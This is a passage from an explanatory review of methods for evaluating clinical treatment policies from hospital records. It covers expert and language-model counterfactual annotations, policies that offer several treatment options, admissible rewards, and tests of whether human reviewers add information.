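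$$\hat V_{\text{DM-IS}^+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[\hat R(s_i,\pi_e) + \sum_a w_i^a\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s_i)}{\pi_b^+(a\mid s_i)}\left(c_i^a-\hat R(s_i,a)\right)\right]$$

and DM⁺-IS⁺, which is the second formula with $\hat R^+$ in place of $\hat R$. For the same 100 patients, they give these results:

| Variant | Where it uses annotations | Model's prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
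| DM⁺-IS | Model only | 78% | −8 points | 70% |
| DM-IS⁺ | Correction only | 70% | +8 points | 78% |
| DM⁺-IS⁺ | Both | 78% | 0 | 78% |

In DM⁺-IS, the doctors' answers mislead the model, but the correction is based on comparing its predictions with real patients' outcomes. The model predicted 15.6 recoveries among the 20 patients who received a vasopressor, and there were 14. Each of these patients has a weight of 5, so the correction is 5 × (−1.6)/100, or −8 percentage points. In DM-IS⁺, the model is right, but the correction moves the estimate towards the doctors' answers. In DM⁺-IS⁺, the model and the correction share the same mistake, so the correction is zero and the mistake remains.

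Mandyam and colleagues prove that DM⁺-IS is unbiased no matter how wrong the annotations are, while the other two variants have the same bias as the Tang and Wiens estimator. The proof assumes that the researchers know the behaviour probabilities and fit the model on different patients from those used in the correction. Errors in the behaviour probabilities bias all three variants.

DM⁺-IS was the least sensitive to bad annotations in the experiments. It was the best or close to the best in simulations of phone prompts that encourage people to walk and of a single treatment decision in sepsis, even when the researchers also gave it a poor reward model. Treating annotations as extra records failed again. In a simple two-state test with perfect annotations, this approach had a typical error of 0.317, compared with 0.108 for a standard doubly robust estimate without annotations.

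The researchers also used 652 records of potassium treatment from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston hospital database. They used data from patients without kidney disease to estimate the value of the dosing policy doctors followed for patients with it. OpenAI's o1, a language model, supplied the annotations. With 100 annotations, DM⁺-IS had the lowest error of all the methods and the Tang and Wiens estimator had the highest. More annotations improved DM⁺-IS up to a point and then made no difference.

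### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee for DM⁺-IS requires the original records to include every action the policy might take, so it doesn't apply to untried actions, where annotations are most needed. Suppose a policy would give 30% of patients a drug that the hospital has never used. Doctors expect 80% of those patients to recover, but in fact 60% would. No real patient received the drug, so the correction can't remove this error. All three variants overestimate the policy's value by 0.3 × 20, or six percentage points.

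The annotations can still be useful. Ordinary importance sampling counts those patients' rewards as zero, so its estimate would be 18 points too low. The correction also still works for the other 70% of patients. Any bias from the predictions equals their error multiplied by the share of patients who would get the untried drug. If doctors could be wrong by up to 20 points in either direction, researchers can report the value with a margin of six points on each side, in addition to sampling error. The result then depends on a judgement about how wrong the doctors could be, much as a sensitivity analysis depends on an assumed strength of confounding.

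An action that staff rarely take is almost as hard to evaluate as one they never take. Suppose staff give a vasopressor to one patient in 1,000 on average, the records contain 1,000 patients, and the new policy would give it to everyone. The chance that no patient in the records received it is about 37%, and the estimate is then whatever the doctors predicted. If exactly one patient received it, the correction cancels the prediction and the estimate is 0% or 100%, depending on what happened to that patient. The estimator is unbiased, but that only means its errors would average out over many sets of records, which doesn't help a hospital that has one set.

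Another drawback of the guarantee is that the correction cancels the doctors' knowledge along with their mistakes. In the earlier example of grey-looking patients, 70% of all 200 patients would recover with a vasopressor, but the records show only 58% because staff gave it mostly to patients who looked grey. Suppose doctors who had seen the patients correctly predicted that 82 of the 100 who got fluid would have recovered with a vasopressor. Adding the 58 real recoveries gives 140 out of 200, so the equal-weight estimator gets the right answer, 70%. DM⁺-IS also starts at 70%, but its model predicts 70 recoveries among the 100 vasopressor patients and only 58 recovered, so the correction lowers the estimate to 58%.

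So the best estimator depends on whether the records or the experts are more trustworthy. When the records are free of confounding, DM⁺-IS makes good use of unreliable experts. When the experts know something important that the records lack, an estimator can benefit only if it lets them change the answer, which also exposes it to their errors.

These estimators also need confidence intervals. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *PERRY* that earlier ways of adding artificial data had no sound method for calculating them, and propose two. Both methods add simulated patient histories instead of experts' predictions, and work for sequences of decisions. One starts with the average simulated result for a given kind of patient. It then measures how far simulated results differ from real ones, weights those differences to match the new policy, and uses them to set the width of the interval.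 In tests on inventory management, robotics, sepsis and MIMIC-IV, the intervals contained the true value as often as intended and were at least as narrow as those from real data alone. But the weighting still requires real patients whose treatment resembled the new policy.

### How many annotations to collect

For DM⁺-IS, annotations affect only the variance, but bad ones can increase it. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when an annotation is worth collecting. Looking at one state and action in isolation, the first annotation does no harm if

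$$\epsilon^2 \le (1-\pi_b)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2-\Delta\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the annotator's average error, $n$ is the number of real outcomes used to fit the model, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\Delta$ is the extra variance of the annotations.

For the 20 vasopressor patients above, with $\Delta = 0$, the first annotation does no harm even if the annotator is wrong by 42 percentage points on average. But by the same analysis, collecting as many annotations as possible is best only if the average error is below about 6.5 points. With an average error of 20 points, the best number is two, and six or more are worse than none. If a source has a small average error but a lot of noise, the first few annotations do harm and a large batch helps.

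Xiang and colleagues also developed an algorithm that divides an annotation budget among several sources and can combine sources whose errors go in opposite directions. In a simulated clinic, it reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% compared with using no annotations. In a test based on 6.1 million answers from an online tutoring system, with three language models as annotators, the reduction was 10.77%. These gains are modest. Mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of records in the evaluation, so about 26% and 12% more records, respectively, would achieve the same reductions.

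The algorithm requires an estimate of how wrong each source tends to be. When the researchers estimated this from a pilot sample, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. But a pilot has to compare predictions with real outcomes of the same treatment, and a treatment that nobody has received has no outcomes.

### Language models as annotators

*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) replaced the experts with five language models: OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It studied hospital patients in MIMIC-IV outside intensive care. Of these, 1,622 had received potassium through a drip and 1,187 had received concentrated salt solution to raise their sodium.

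Each model received a summary of the patient's condition over the previous four hours and advice from the medical reference work UpToDate on which facts matter most. It then predicted the patient's potassium or sodium level three hours after a dose the patient had not been given. A formula turned the predicted level into a reward, which was 1 inside the normal range and lower outside it.

The researchers needed a true value to compare with their estimates, so they divided the patients into two groups. They used one group's records to estimate the value of the policy that doctors had followed for the other group, and took that other group's average reward as the true value. They divided the patients by sex, by whether they had a relevant disease, and by whether they had received low or high doses.

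The annotations helped most when the two groups had been treated most differently. When the groups were divided by dose, the best model's annotations reduced the error by 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When they were divided by sex, doctors had treated both groups almost identically and the error was already near zero, so the annotations could do little to reduce it. Improvement levelled off at around 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Averaging the potassium predictions of o1 and o3-mini gave worse results than using o1 alone.

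The division by dose comes closer than anything else in these studies to testing annotations where support is nearly missing. The result is encouraging but calls for caution, partly because the "true" value came from different patients. If the patients on high doses already had lower potassium, their average reward is not what the low-dose patients would have experienced on high doses. The researchers reproduced doctors' dosing decisions with over 90% accuracy, but this does not make the two groups comparable.

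The reward for potassium also changes surprisingly little with the potassium level. A dangerously high level of 6.5 still gets a reward of about 0.73, while a moderately low sodium level of 125 gets almost none. The potassium estimate could therefore be very accurate without showing whether a policy is safe.

Mandyam and colleagues could check the models' predictions only for doses that patients had received. They sorted potassium and sodium levels into four bands and measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The models scored 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. The potassium scores are hard to interpret because if 90% of patients ended up in the same band, always predicting that band would score about 0.85.

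The researchers suggest deciding when to stop collecting annotations by measuring how evenly the data cover the possible doses. Further annotations helped little once the coverage was nearly even. But this measure doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, so random numbers attached to the same doses would score just as well.

*APRIL* used the direct method with annotations, without a correction from real outcomes, because the researchers had to estimate the behaviour policy and did not want errors in it to affect the result. This choice is reasonable, but the proof for DM⁺-IS does not apply to it, and the models' errors enter the estimate.

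### Estimating people's ratings of a policy

People can also supply the reward. A patient may rate a course of treatment after it ends, and a hospital may want to know how patients would rate a different policy. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues estimate these ratings from past records and ratings. Each person rates only what happened to them, so nobody has to imagine an untried treatment.

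A long series of decisions receives only one rating, which makes importance sampling very unstable. Gao and colleagues train a model to divide the final rating into a reward for each step. The discounted step rewards must add up to the rating, and similar situations should receive similar rewards. Researchers can then apply any standard off-policy method.

This gave more accurate estimates than applying existing methods directly. The tests covered brain stimulation in four people with Parkinson's disease, a tutoring system for computer science students, and a simulated task of answering questions about images. In some of these settings, people's ratings correlated very little with the reward the system was designed to maximise, so a high estimated rating cannot replace a good estimate of survival or recovery.

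### How accurate are the experts?

None of the annotation experiments used predictions from human experts. Tang and Wiens used simulated predictions, *CANDOR* used simulations and o1, *APRIL* used language models, and Xiang and colleagues used simulations and language models. The mathematics shows what would follow from clinicians' errors of a given size, but these studies provide no evidence of how large those errors are.

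Doctors might be good at predicting a patient's potassium level three hours after a dose, because the body's response is fairly regular. Predicting survival after a different sequence of treatments over three days is much harder. Doctors may also be most confident about treatments they use often, which already have plenty of recorded outcomes.

It is also unclear what to ask experts. Tang and Wiens suggest studying how to word the question, and whether experts should predict an immediate result or say which treatment would have been better. They note that experts need not see the new policy, which makes it harder for them to favour it. But for a sequence of decisions, the ideal annotation predicts what would happen if the team followed the new policy afterwards. Experts can't predict that without knowing the policy, so researchers can't get this annotation while keeping the policy hidden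 from them.

Predictions from language models are much cheaper than predictions from experts, but they may add less than their number suggests. A model can contribute knowledge from textbooks and trials that a hospital's own records lack, which is probably why the method worked for potassium. However, a model that reads only the record lacks any observation that nobody wrote down, such as that the patient looked grey. Newer models may predict more accurately than those in *APRIL*, but they would still lack this information. A model may also have learned the same conventional beliefs as the doctors, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

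Researchers could measure all this using completed randomised trials. They could show clinicians and language models the patients' records, hide the treatments and outcomes, and ask for a prediction under each treatment. Because treatments were assigned at random, the average prediction for each treatment should match the results of the group that received it. Choosing an unpublished trial would keep clinicians and models from remembering the results.

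## Should the statistics offer several options and leave the choice to people?

Even after experts have corrected records and predicted the outcomes of untried actions, the estimated values of several policies may be too close to rank. An algorithm that reports only the highest value then recommends a policy whose advantage is small and may be due to chance. One of Doshi-Velez's two proposals in 2019 was to show people all the leading options instead.

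The argument for offering several options is that the reward leaves out some differences between treatments. Researchers often score only survival because it is a clear goal and easy to measure. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that many treatments may then look almost equal although they differ in other ways. Two doses of a drug might keep the same number of patients alive while the larger one causes worse side effects. A patient may prefer the less invasive of two treatments with similar prospects. An expert may also find one option more plausible than another because of how the drug works.

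### Choosing a policy and choosing a treatment

A department can choose one policy for all its patients, or a doctor can choose a treatment for each patient. Two policies with the same average outcome can still differ greatly for individual patients, so choosing case by case can improve or worsen the average. Suppose half of all patients with low blood pressure have fluid in their lungs, and 80% of them survive if given a vasopressor but only 60% if given more fluid. For the other half, these rates are reversed. Either treatment, given to everyone, leads to 70% survival, so the department loses nothing by picking either. But a doctor who listens to each patient's lungs and always picks the better treatment could reach 80%, while one who always picks the worse treatment would get 60%.

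Choosing again at every step is also risky because some treatments only work as part of a consistent plan. Masood and Doshi-Velez give the example of recovering through surgery or through prolonged therapy. Half of one plan followed by half of the other may be worse than either. A method that lets doctors pick any listed action at any step must leave out actions that are good only in combination. Masood and Doshi-Velez consider this too restrictive for some problems, so they search for whole policies.

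### Finding policies that differ

Their algorithm finds one policy at a time. The first simply maximises the expected return, and each later one maximises

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{return}}(\theta) + \alpha \min_m \text{MMD}^2(p_\theta, q_m)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of patient histories that the new policy would produce, $q_m$ is the distribution under earlier policy $m$, and $\alpha$ sets how much difference counts relative to return. Only the most similar earlier policy matters, so a new policy can't score well by differing from some of them while copying another. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, depends on how similar pairs of histories are:

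$$\text{MMD}^2(p,q) = K_{pp} + K_{qq} - 2K_{pq}$$

Here $K_{pp}$ and $K_{qq}$ are the average similarities between two histories from the same policy, and $K_{pq}$ is the average similarity between one history from each policy. The distance is large when histories from the same policy resemble each other much more than they resemble histories from the other policy.

When only past records are available, the method cannot generate new histories, so it compares the probabilities that the policies assign to the recorded ones. It also replaces the expected return with a measure of how likely the recorded histories are under the new policy, which keeps that policy close to what staff did.

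Masood and Doshi-Velez applied this version to 9,860 intensive-care stays involving low blood pressure and found four policies, each with an estimated value of about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians. For one patient, the first policy almost always chose a low vasopressor dose with a medium amount of fluid, while two others gave more weight to medium and high vasopressor doses. The researchers concluded that the four could not be told apart by value alone and proposed that clinicians review them all. They reported no margins of error for these values, so the policies' true values could be further apart than the estimates.

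Futoma and colleagues developed this idea further in SODA-RL, which trains four policies at once. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\lambda\, D(\Pi) - L(\Pi, \pi_b)$$

where $D$ is the average difference between pairs of policies in the collection $\Pi$, $L$ is their average difference from the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. A safety mask also forbids any action that clinicians rarely took in similar states. In the main results, an action had to appear in more than about 3 of the 100 most similar states.

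The researchers used the reward only after this training, to estimate each policy's value on 3,142 test stays. They discarded policies with an effective sample size below 50. They also removed one part of the method at a time to see what each part contributed. The average return in the test records, which estimates the value of the clinicians' policy, was 37.9.

| Version | Policies kept | Average estimated value | Average effective sample size | Difference between policies |
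|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3 | 35.4 | 222 | 2.05 |
| Without the diversity term | 4 | 36.7 | 284 | 0.00 |
| Without the closeness term | 4 | 35.9 | 311 | 3.27 |
| Without the safety mask | 2 | 41.7 | 235 | 2.90 |

Without the diversity term, the four policies were practically identical, so people had no real choice between them. The version without the mask had the highest estimated value, but its policies gave a noticeable probability to forbidden actions about 29,000 times. That estimate is the least trustworthy of the four, even though its effective sample size looks no worse than the others'.

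Futoma and colleagues describe the full method's policies as roughly equal to current practice, but the policies' average estimated value was 6.5% lower. The published spread measures how much the estimated values vary from policy to policy, so we can't tell from it whether the gap is due to chance.

In one of their examples, 14 of the 20 possible treatments for a 79-year-old patient passed the mask. One policy strongly favoured a low vasopressor dose without fluid, which is what staff gave. Another favoured a medium dose, and a third spread its probability over several treatments. The patient's blood pressure was 77 mmHg, already above the usual target, so a doctor might first ask why the patient needed a vasopressor at all. Futoma and colleagues propose that experts review such collections of policies before anyone uses them at the bedside. The review would start with patients' charts and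 perhaps end in a trial.

### Treatments within a margin of the best

Tang and colleagues took the other approach and listed several acceptable actions for each state. They call this a set-valued policy. Because nobody knows which action the doctor will pick, they define its value by the worst permitted choice:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{a \in \pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the set of actions offered in state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after action $a$ if the doctor also makes the worst permitted choice at every later step. The policy is near-optimal with margin $\zeta$ (zeta) if, in every state,

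$$V^{\pi}(s) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value.

A simpler method calculates the best policy first and then offers every action whose value is within 5% of the best. This can lose much more than 5% overall, because those values assume that the doctor will choose perfectly from then on. If the doctor gives up 5% of the remaining value at each of ten steps, the patient ends up with $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the best achievable value. In a simulated navigation task, this method lost more than the stated margin at the small values of $\zeta$ that a hospital would want.

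Tang and colleagues therefore include an action only if $Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s)$. Their algorithm first estimates $V^*$. For each recorded step, it then finds the actions in the next state that currently meet the threshold and updates its estimate using the worst of them, or using the best action if none qualifies. They prove that this procedure finds a unique solution if rewards are never negative and a patient can never return to an earlier state. Neither condition held in their sepsis study, where death scored −100 and patients could return to earlier states.

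That study used 20,940 patients and 750 states, much like the AI Clinician. The team changed the fluid levels on a critical-care physician's advice to match the amounts doctors give. They also excluded treatments seen fewer than five times in a state. With $\zeta = 0.05$, half the states had more than one acceptable treatment.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
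|---|---|---|
| Single best action | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Set-valued policy, 5% margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The clinicians' average return was 73.1. The set-valued estimates assume that the doctor usually picks at random from the set. By the first estimator, even picking this way lowers the average return by 8%, which is more than the margin that was supposed to cover the worst choice.

A 5% margin also permits more harm than it seems to. Survival scored +100 and death −100, so ignoring discounting, a value of 91.6 means that 4.2% of patients die. Giving up 5% of that value raises deaths to 6.5%, or about 2.3 more per hundred patients. If the researchers had scored survival as 1 and death as 0, the same 5% would have allowed about 4.8 more deaths per hundred. A hospital should therefore set the margin in deaths or another outcome it understands, rather than as a percentage of a score.

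Tang and colleagues chose a percentage rather than a fixed number of points because a loss that is tolerable for a fairly healthy patient could be disastrous for a very sick one. They found fewer alternatives for sicker patients and suggested that the choice of treatment matters more for these patients. That may be true, but using a percentage also contributes to the pattern, because 5% of a low value is a narrower margin.

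Many of the sets made clinical sense, for example by grouping similar amounts of fluid. But the algorithm also rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The researchers suggest that some patients are so ill that heavy treatment and no treatment lead to similar outcomes. Another possible explanation is that the states mix sicker and healthier patients, the problem that Liu and colleagues found in similar data. A doctor probably wouldn't consider these options interchangeable, which is a good reason to have a person look at the list and not to describe everything on it as safe.

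### Which rewards can the records evaluate?

People can also choose between rewards. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* trained policies with three rewards, one based on blood pressure and urine, one on the estimated risk of death, and one on final survival. But a reward that sounds sensible may lead to a policy that people can't evaluate from the records.

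Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to exclude such rewards. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of several goals, with weights $w$. If $\pi_w$ is the best policy for those weights and $V_w$ is value measured with them, a reward is admissible if

$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c} \le \frac{V_w(\pi_b)}{V_w(\pi_w)} \le \Delta_c \quad\text{and}\quad V_w^{\text{lower}}(\pi_w) \ge (1-\Delta_e)\,V_w(\pi_w)$$

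The first condition keeps the new policy's value near that of past practice, and the second requires the lower confidence bound on the new policy's value to be close to the estimate. The user chooses the thresholds $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_e$. If a proposed reward fails, the algorithm rules out a region of weights that includes that reward's weights, moves to the nearest remaining weights and tries again.

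The first condition also rejects a reward if its best policy looks much better than current practice. Prasad and colleagues reason that a large departure from experts' behaviour more likely means that the designer forgot a constraint than that the experts were badly wrong. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents the method from finding a large improvement.

They tested it on decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator, using 6,883 admissions. The reward could penalise more than 48 hours on the ventilator, having to reinsert the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs after its removal. When the algorithm started from a reward that considered only time on the ventilator, it reduced the weight on that goal from 1 to 0.72 and gave the other two 0.14 each. The effective sample size rose from 8 to 14. When the algorithm started from equal weights, the effective sample size rose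 from 16 to 33. Even the higher figures represent very little evidence, given that there were 3,883 test admissions.

An admissible reward may still be clinically wrong. When the researchers started with vital signs alone, the algorithm gave the penalty for reinserting the tube a weight of −0.21, which makes a failed removal count slightly in the policy's favour. Any intensive-care doctor would reject that. The method can show people which rewards they can evaluate with the records, but someone still has to check that the reward describes what patients need.

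*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) shows the same trade-off between a policy's estimated value and the evidence supporting it. The policy with the highest estimated value (−3.02, against −8.83 for clinicians) also departed furthest from the recorded treatments. Another policy had a lower estimated value, −6.90, but stayed close to those treatments, and the researchers thought clinicians were more likely to adopt it.

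### A wildfire game with narrowed choices

None of these medical studies measured what happens when people choose from the options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a computer game about fighting wildfires. The study recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games.

The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, some of which were burning. On each turn, the player put out the fire on one tile, and the other fires could spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where there were more trees. A fire left alone burned out after three turns. Players tried to save as many tiles as possible, and the best 10% received double pay.

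An AI system trained on 150,000 simulated games gave each available tile a score $\tilde q$ between 0 and 1. The player could choose only the top-scoring tile $a_{(1)}$ and any other tile $a$ for which

$$\tilde q(s,a) + W \ge \tilde q(s,a_{(1)}) - \varepsilon$$

The setting $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) controls how much freedom the player has, and $W$ is a small random boost, usually around 0.01. For example, if the scores are 1, 0.93 and 0.85, then with $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and $W = 0.01$ the cut-off is 0.89 and the player can choose between two tiles. The player can choose any tile when $\varepsilon = 1$, but usually only the tile the AI scores highest when $\varepsilon = 0$.

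The random boost makes average performance change smoothly as $\varepsilon$ changes, so games at one setting also give information about nearby settings. The researchers used this to design a search algorithm that divides the range of settings into intervals and tries the midpoint of each. It then drops the intervals that do clearly worse than the best one, splits each remaining interval in half, and repeats with more games per interval.

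In tests on the players' results, this search came closer to the best setting than spreading the same number of trials evenly across 100 intervals. But one successful run was allowed 30,000 trials, almost twice the 16,000 games that people had played, and in a hospital each trial would be a patient's course of treatment.

At the best setting, players scored 29.65% better than people playing without restrictions and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score counted tiles that caught fire, so they lost roughly 30% and 2% fewer tiles. The AI was much better than unaided players, but players who chose among its leading options still improved on its first choice. This result is an example of complementarity, where a person and a system do better together than either does alone.

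The gain over unaided players is too large to be chance, but the gain over the AI is less certain. It was statistically significant, but the researchers appear to have picked the best range of settings, 0.08 to 0.12, from the same games they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. Testing new players with a setting fixed in advance would give a fairer estimate.

Straitouri and colleagues argue that their method will perform at least as well as either the person or the AI alone, because the search can always return to giving the person full freedom or none. This holds only on average, and only if the search finds the right setting. Their experiment had no group that saw the AI's advice but could ignore it, so it can't show whether restricting people's choices works better than advising them.

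The restriction would be serious in intensive care. If a system has no data showing that a patient's lungs are full of fluid, it may offer only different amounts of fluid, and the doctor could not choose a vasopressor. The researchers acknowledge that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety and fairness. They also note that they tested only one toy task and used the same $\varepsilon$ in every situation, although some situations may need more freedom than others.

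### Prediction sets

The wildfire system grew out of earlier work on prediction sets, in which a system lists several possible labels, such as diagnoses, and a person must pick one of them. Straitouri and colleagues report that people using these systems also did better than either people or the systems alone, without having to judge when to trust the machine.

The best length for a list of options depends on how well the person choosing from it can recognise the right answer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes. An ideal expert always recognises the right label if it is on the list, while a guesser picks at random. If the list contains the right label 95% of the time and always has five entries, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser 19%. Shortening the list to two entries might reduce its coverage to 90%. The expert's accuracy would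 then fall to 90%, but the guesser's would rise to 45%.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) favours asking experts who would probably choose a label from the list even if they hadn't seen it.

These results don't transfer easily to treatment. The right diagnosis can often be confirmed later, so researchers can check how often the list includes it, but with treatments, nobody sees what the other options would have done.

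### Equivalent or only indistinguishable?

The safety argument for offering several options is that a poor choice can't do much harm. This argument holds if the options are equivalent, meaning their true values differ by no more than an agreed margin. If every policy on a list has a true survival rate within two percentage points of the best, adopting the worst one lowers the survival rate by at most two points compared with the best. But the argument fails if the options are indistinguishable only because there is too little data to tell which is better.

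Suppose 80% of patients would survive under policy A and 70% under policy B, and each estimate has an effective sample size of 50, the minimum that Futoma and colleagues accepted. Even if both estimates are exactly right, their 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% and 57% to 83%, which overlap widely. A standard test would detect the difference only about one time in five. If a hospital treated the policies as interchangeable and chose B because it was cheaper, about 100 more patients in every thousand would die.

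Two policies can be shown to be equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin. If both have 80% survival and the margin is two percentage points, this requires an effective sample size of about 3,000 for each policy, even if the two estimates are exactly equal. Evaluating both policies on the same patients can reduce that number, because some of the errors cancel. But the full version of SODA-RL had an average effective sample size of 222.

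Sepsis research offers a real example of such uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) used a score for organ failure to estimate the values of four learned policies and of the clinicians' decisions. The best policy scored −5.40, with a standard error of 2.10, and the worst −7.32, with a standard error of 2.55. The gap between best and worst is smaller than either standard error, so these estimates don't support the study's conclusion that its own method clearly outperformed the others. They also don't show that all five are about equally good.

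Estimates can also be close because of how researchers fill gaps in the records. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulated test environment built from MIMIC-III. Only about an eighth of its combinations of state and treatment had enough records to estimate what happens next. For the rest, the default setting is that a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common ones in the same state. Under this setting, a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0%, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2%. If rare treatments are instead assumed always to lead to death, the rates are about 1% and 42%. Under the default setting, a method that offered every policy within one percentage point of the clinicians' survival rate would therefore include random treatment among the options.

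Alif and colleagues use the pessimistic assumption to set a lower limit on each policy's value. If rare treatments have no hidden benefit, the default gives an upper limit. One policy is certainly better than another only if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. When at least one of the policies used rare treatments, this test settled 46.3% of comparisons, but only 6.6% without the assumption of no hidden benefit.

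Policies that avoid rare treatments have the same value however researchers fill the gaps in the data on those treatments, which supports using a mask like the one in SODA-RL. But sampling error and confounding still affect those values. In tests on simulators with known outcomes, about one in ten of the supposedly settled comparisons was wrong when researchers estimated the effects of common treatments from limited records.

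Doctors should therefore know whether the listed options are equivalent or only indistinguishable. If they are equivalent, doctors can reasonably choose by cost or by what the patient prefers. If they are only indistinguishable, doctors also have to consider which treatment is more likely to work, using physiology and evidence from trials. Where they have no good reason to prefer one of these options, a randomised trial could assign patients among them. If doctors choose for themselves instead, the new records will again be open to confounding by whatever they saw at the bedside and didn't write down.

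## How can one tell whether human review adds anything?

When a doctor overrides an algorithm's recommendation, the reason may be something seen at the bedside that the records lack, or it may be habit, fatigue or a wrong guess. The records look the same in each case. Comparing how often the doctor and the algorithm are right can't settle whether the doctor's review adds anything, because an expert who is less accurate than an algorithm may still have information unavailable to the algorithm. For some decisions, the comparison isn't even possible because nobody finds out who was right.

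### A less accurate expert can still know more

Imagine 1,000 emergency patients with internal bleeding. Half have a high risk score, and 90% of them turn out to need hospital treatment. The other half have a low score, and 10% of them need it. Admitting everyone with a high score and nobody else would be right for 90% of patients. The emergency doctor is right for only 78%. But the 500 patients with a low score all look alike to the algorithm, and the doctor can partly tell them apart:

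| Low-score patients | Needed treatment | Did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor admitted | 30 | 90 |
| Doctor sent home | 20 | 360 |

A quarter of the patients the doctor admitted needed treatment, compared with about 5% of those sent home. The doctor may have asked patients whether they took blood thinners. If the hospital wants to admit anyone with more than a 15% chance of needing treatment, it should follow the doctor's opinion and admit 120 patients it would have sent home based on the score alone.

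*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes the same situation mathematically. The outcome is $Y = X + U$ plus noise, where the algorithm sees only $X$ and the expert sees both $X$ and $U$. The expert uses only whether each number is positive or negative, and adds some noise. The algorithm can then be much more accurate, although the expert's predictions still contain information about $U$. Another expert might be just as inaccurate but respond only to $X$, and so add nothing. A hospital can't tell from accuracy figures alone which kind of expert it has.

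### Swapping decisions between look-alike patients

Alur and colleagues devised a test for whether a doctor uses relevant information that the patient's record lacks. It compares pairs of patients with identical records, one admitted and the other sent home. If the doctor used only the record, plus some random inconsistency, the two decisions could just as easily have been reversed, so swapping them should increase the number of errors about as often as it reduces it. If the doctor saw something relevant that isn't in the record, swapping should usually increase the number of errors.

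The test first selects $L$ pairs of patients whose records are as similar as possible. It then makes $K$ shuffled copies of the data. In each copy, it swaps the expert's two decisions within each pair with probability one half. The result is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[F(D_k) \le F(D_0)\right]$$

where $F$ counts errors, $D_0$ is the real data and $D_k$ is a shuffled copy. A random draw settles ties. $\tau$ is the share of copies in which the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones, so a very small value means that luck is a poor explanation for the expert's results.

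With yes-or-no decisions, a swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. Most pairs don't meet this condition, so they provide no evidence. The test compares how often the doctor got both decisions right in the remaining pairs with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The test doesn't require a model of how the doctor thinks, and a positive result applies to every algorithm limited to the same inputs. Its weak point is the matching. Alur and colleagues prove that when the expert adds nothing, the chance of a false alarm at significance level $\alpha$ is at most

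$$\alpha + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\right] + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

In each pair, the decisions should have been equally likely to fall the other way round, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest departure from that probability of one half in any pair. If the records in every pair are identical, $\varepsilon$ is zero. But with 100 pairs and an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.01, the middle term is 63%, which makes the guarantee worthless. The test therefore suits short lists of inputs better than full medical records, where close matches are rare.

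### Emergency doctors and internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard points system based on nine characteristics, including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and fainting. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted in that time. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

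| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

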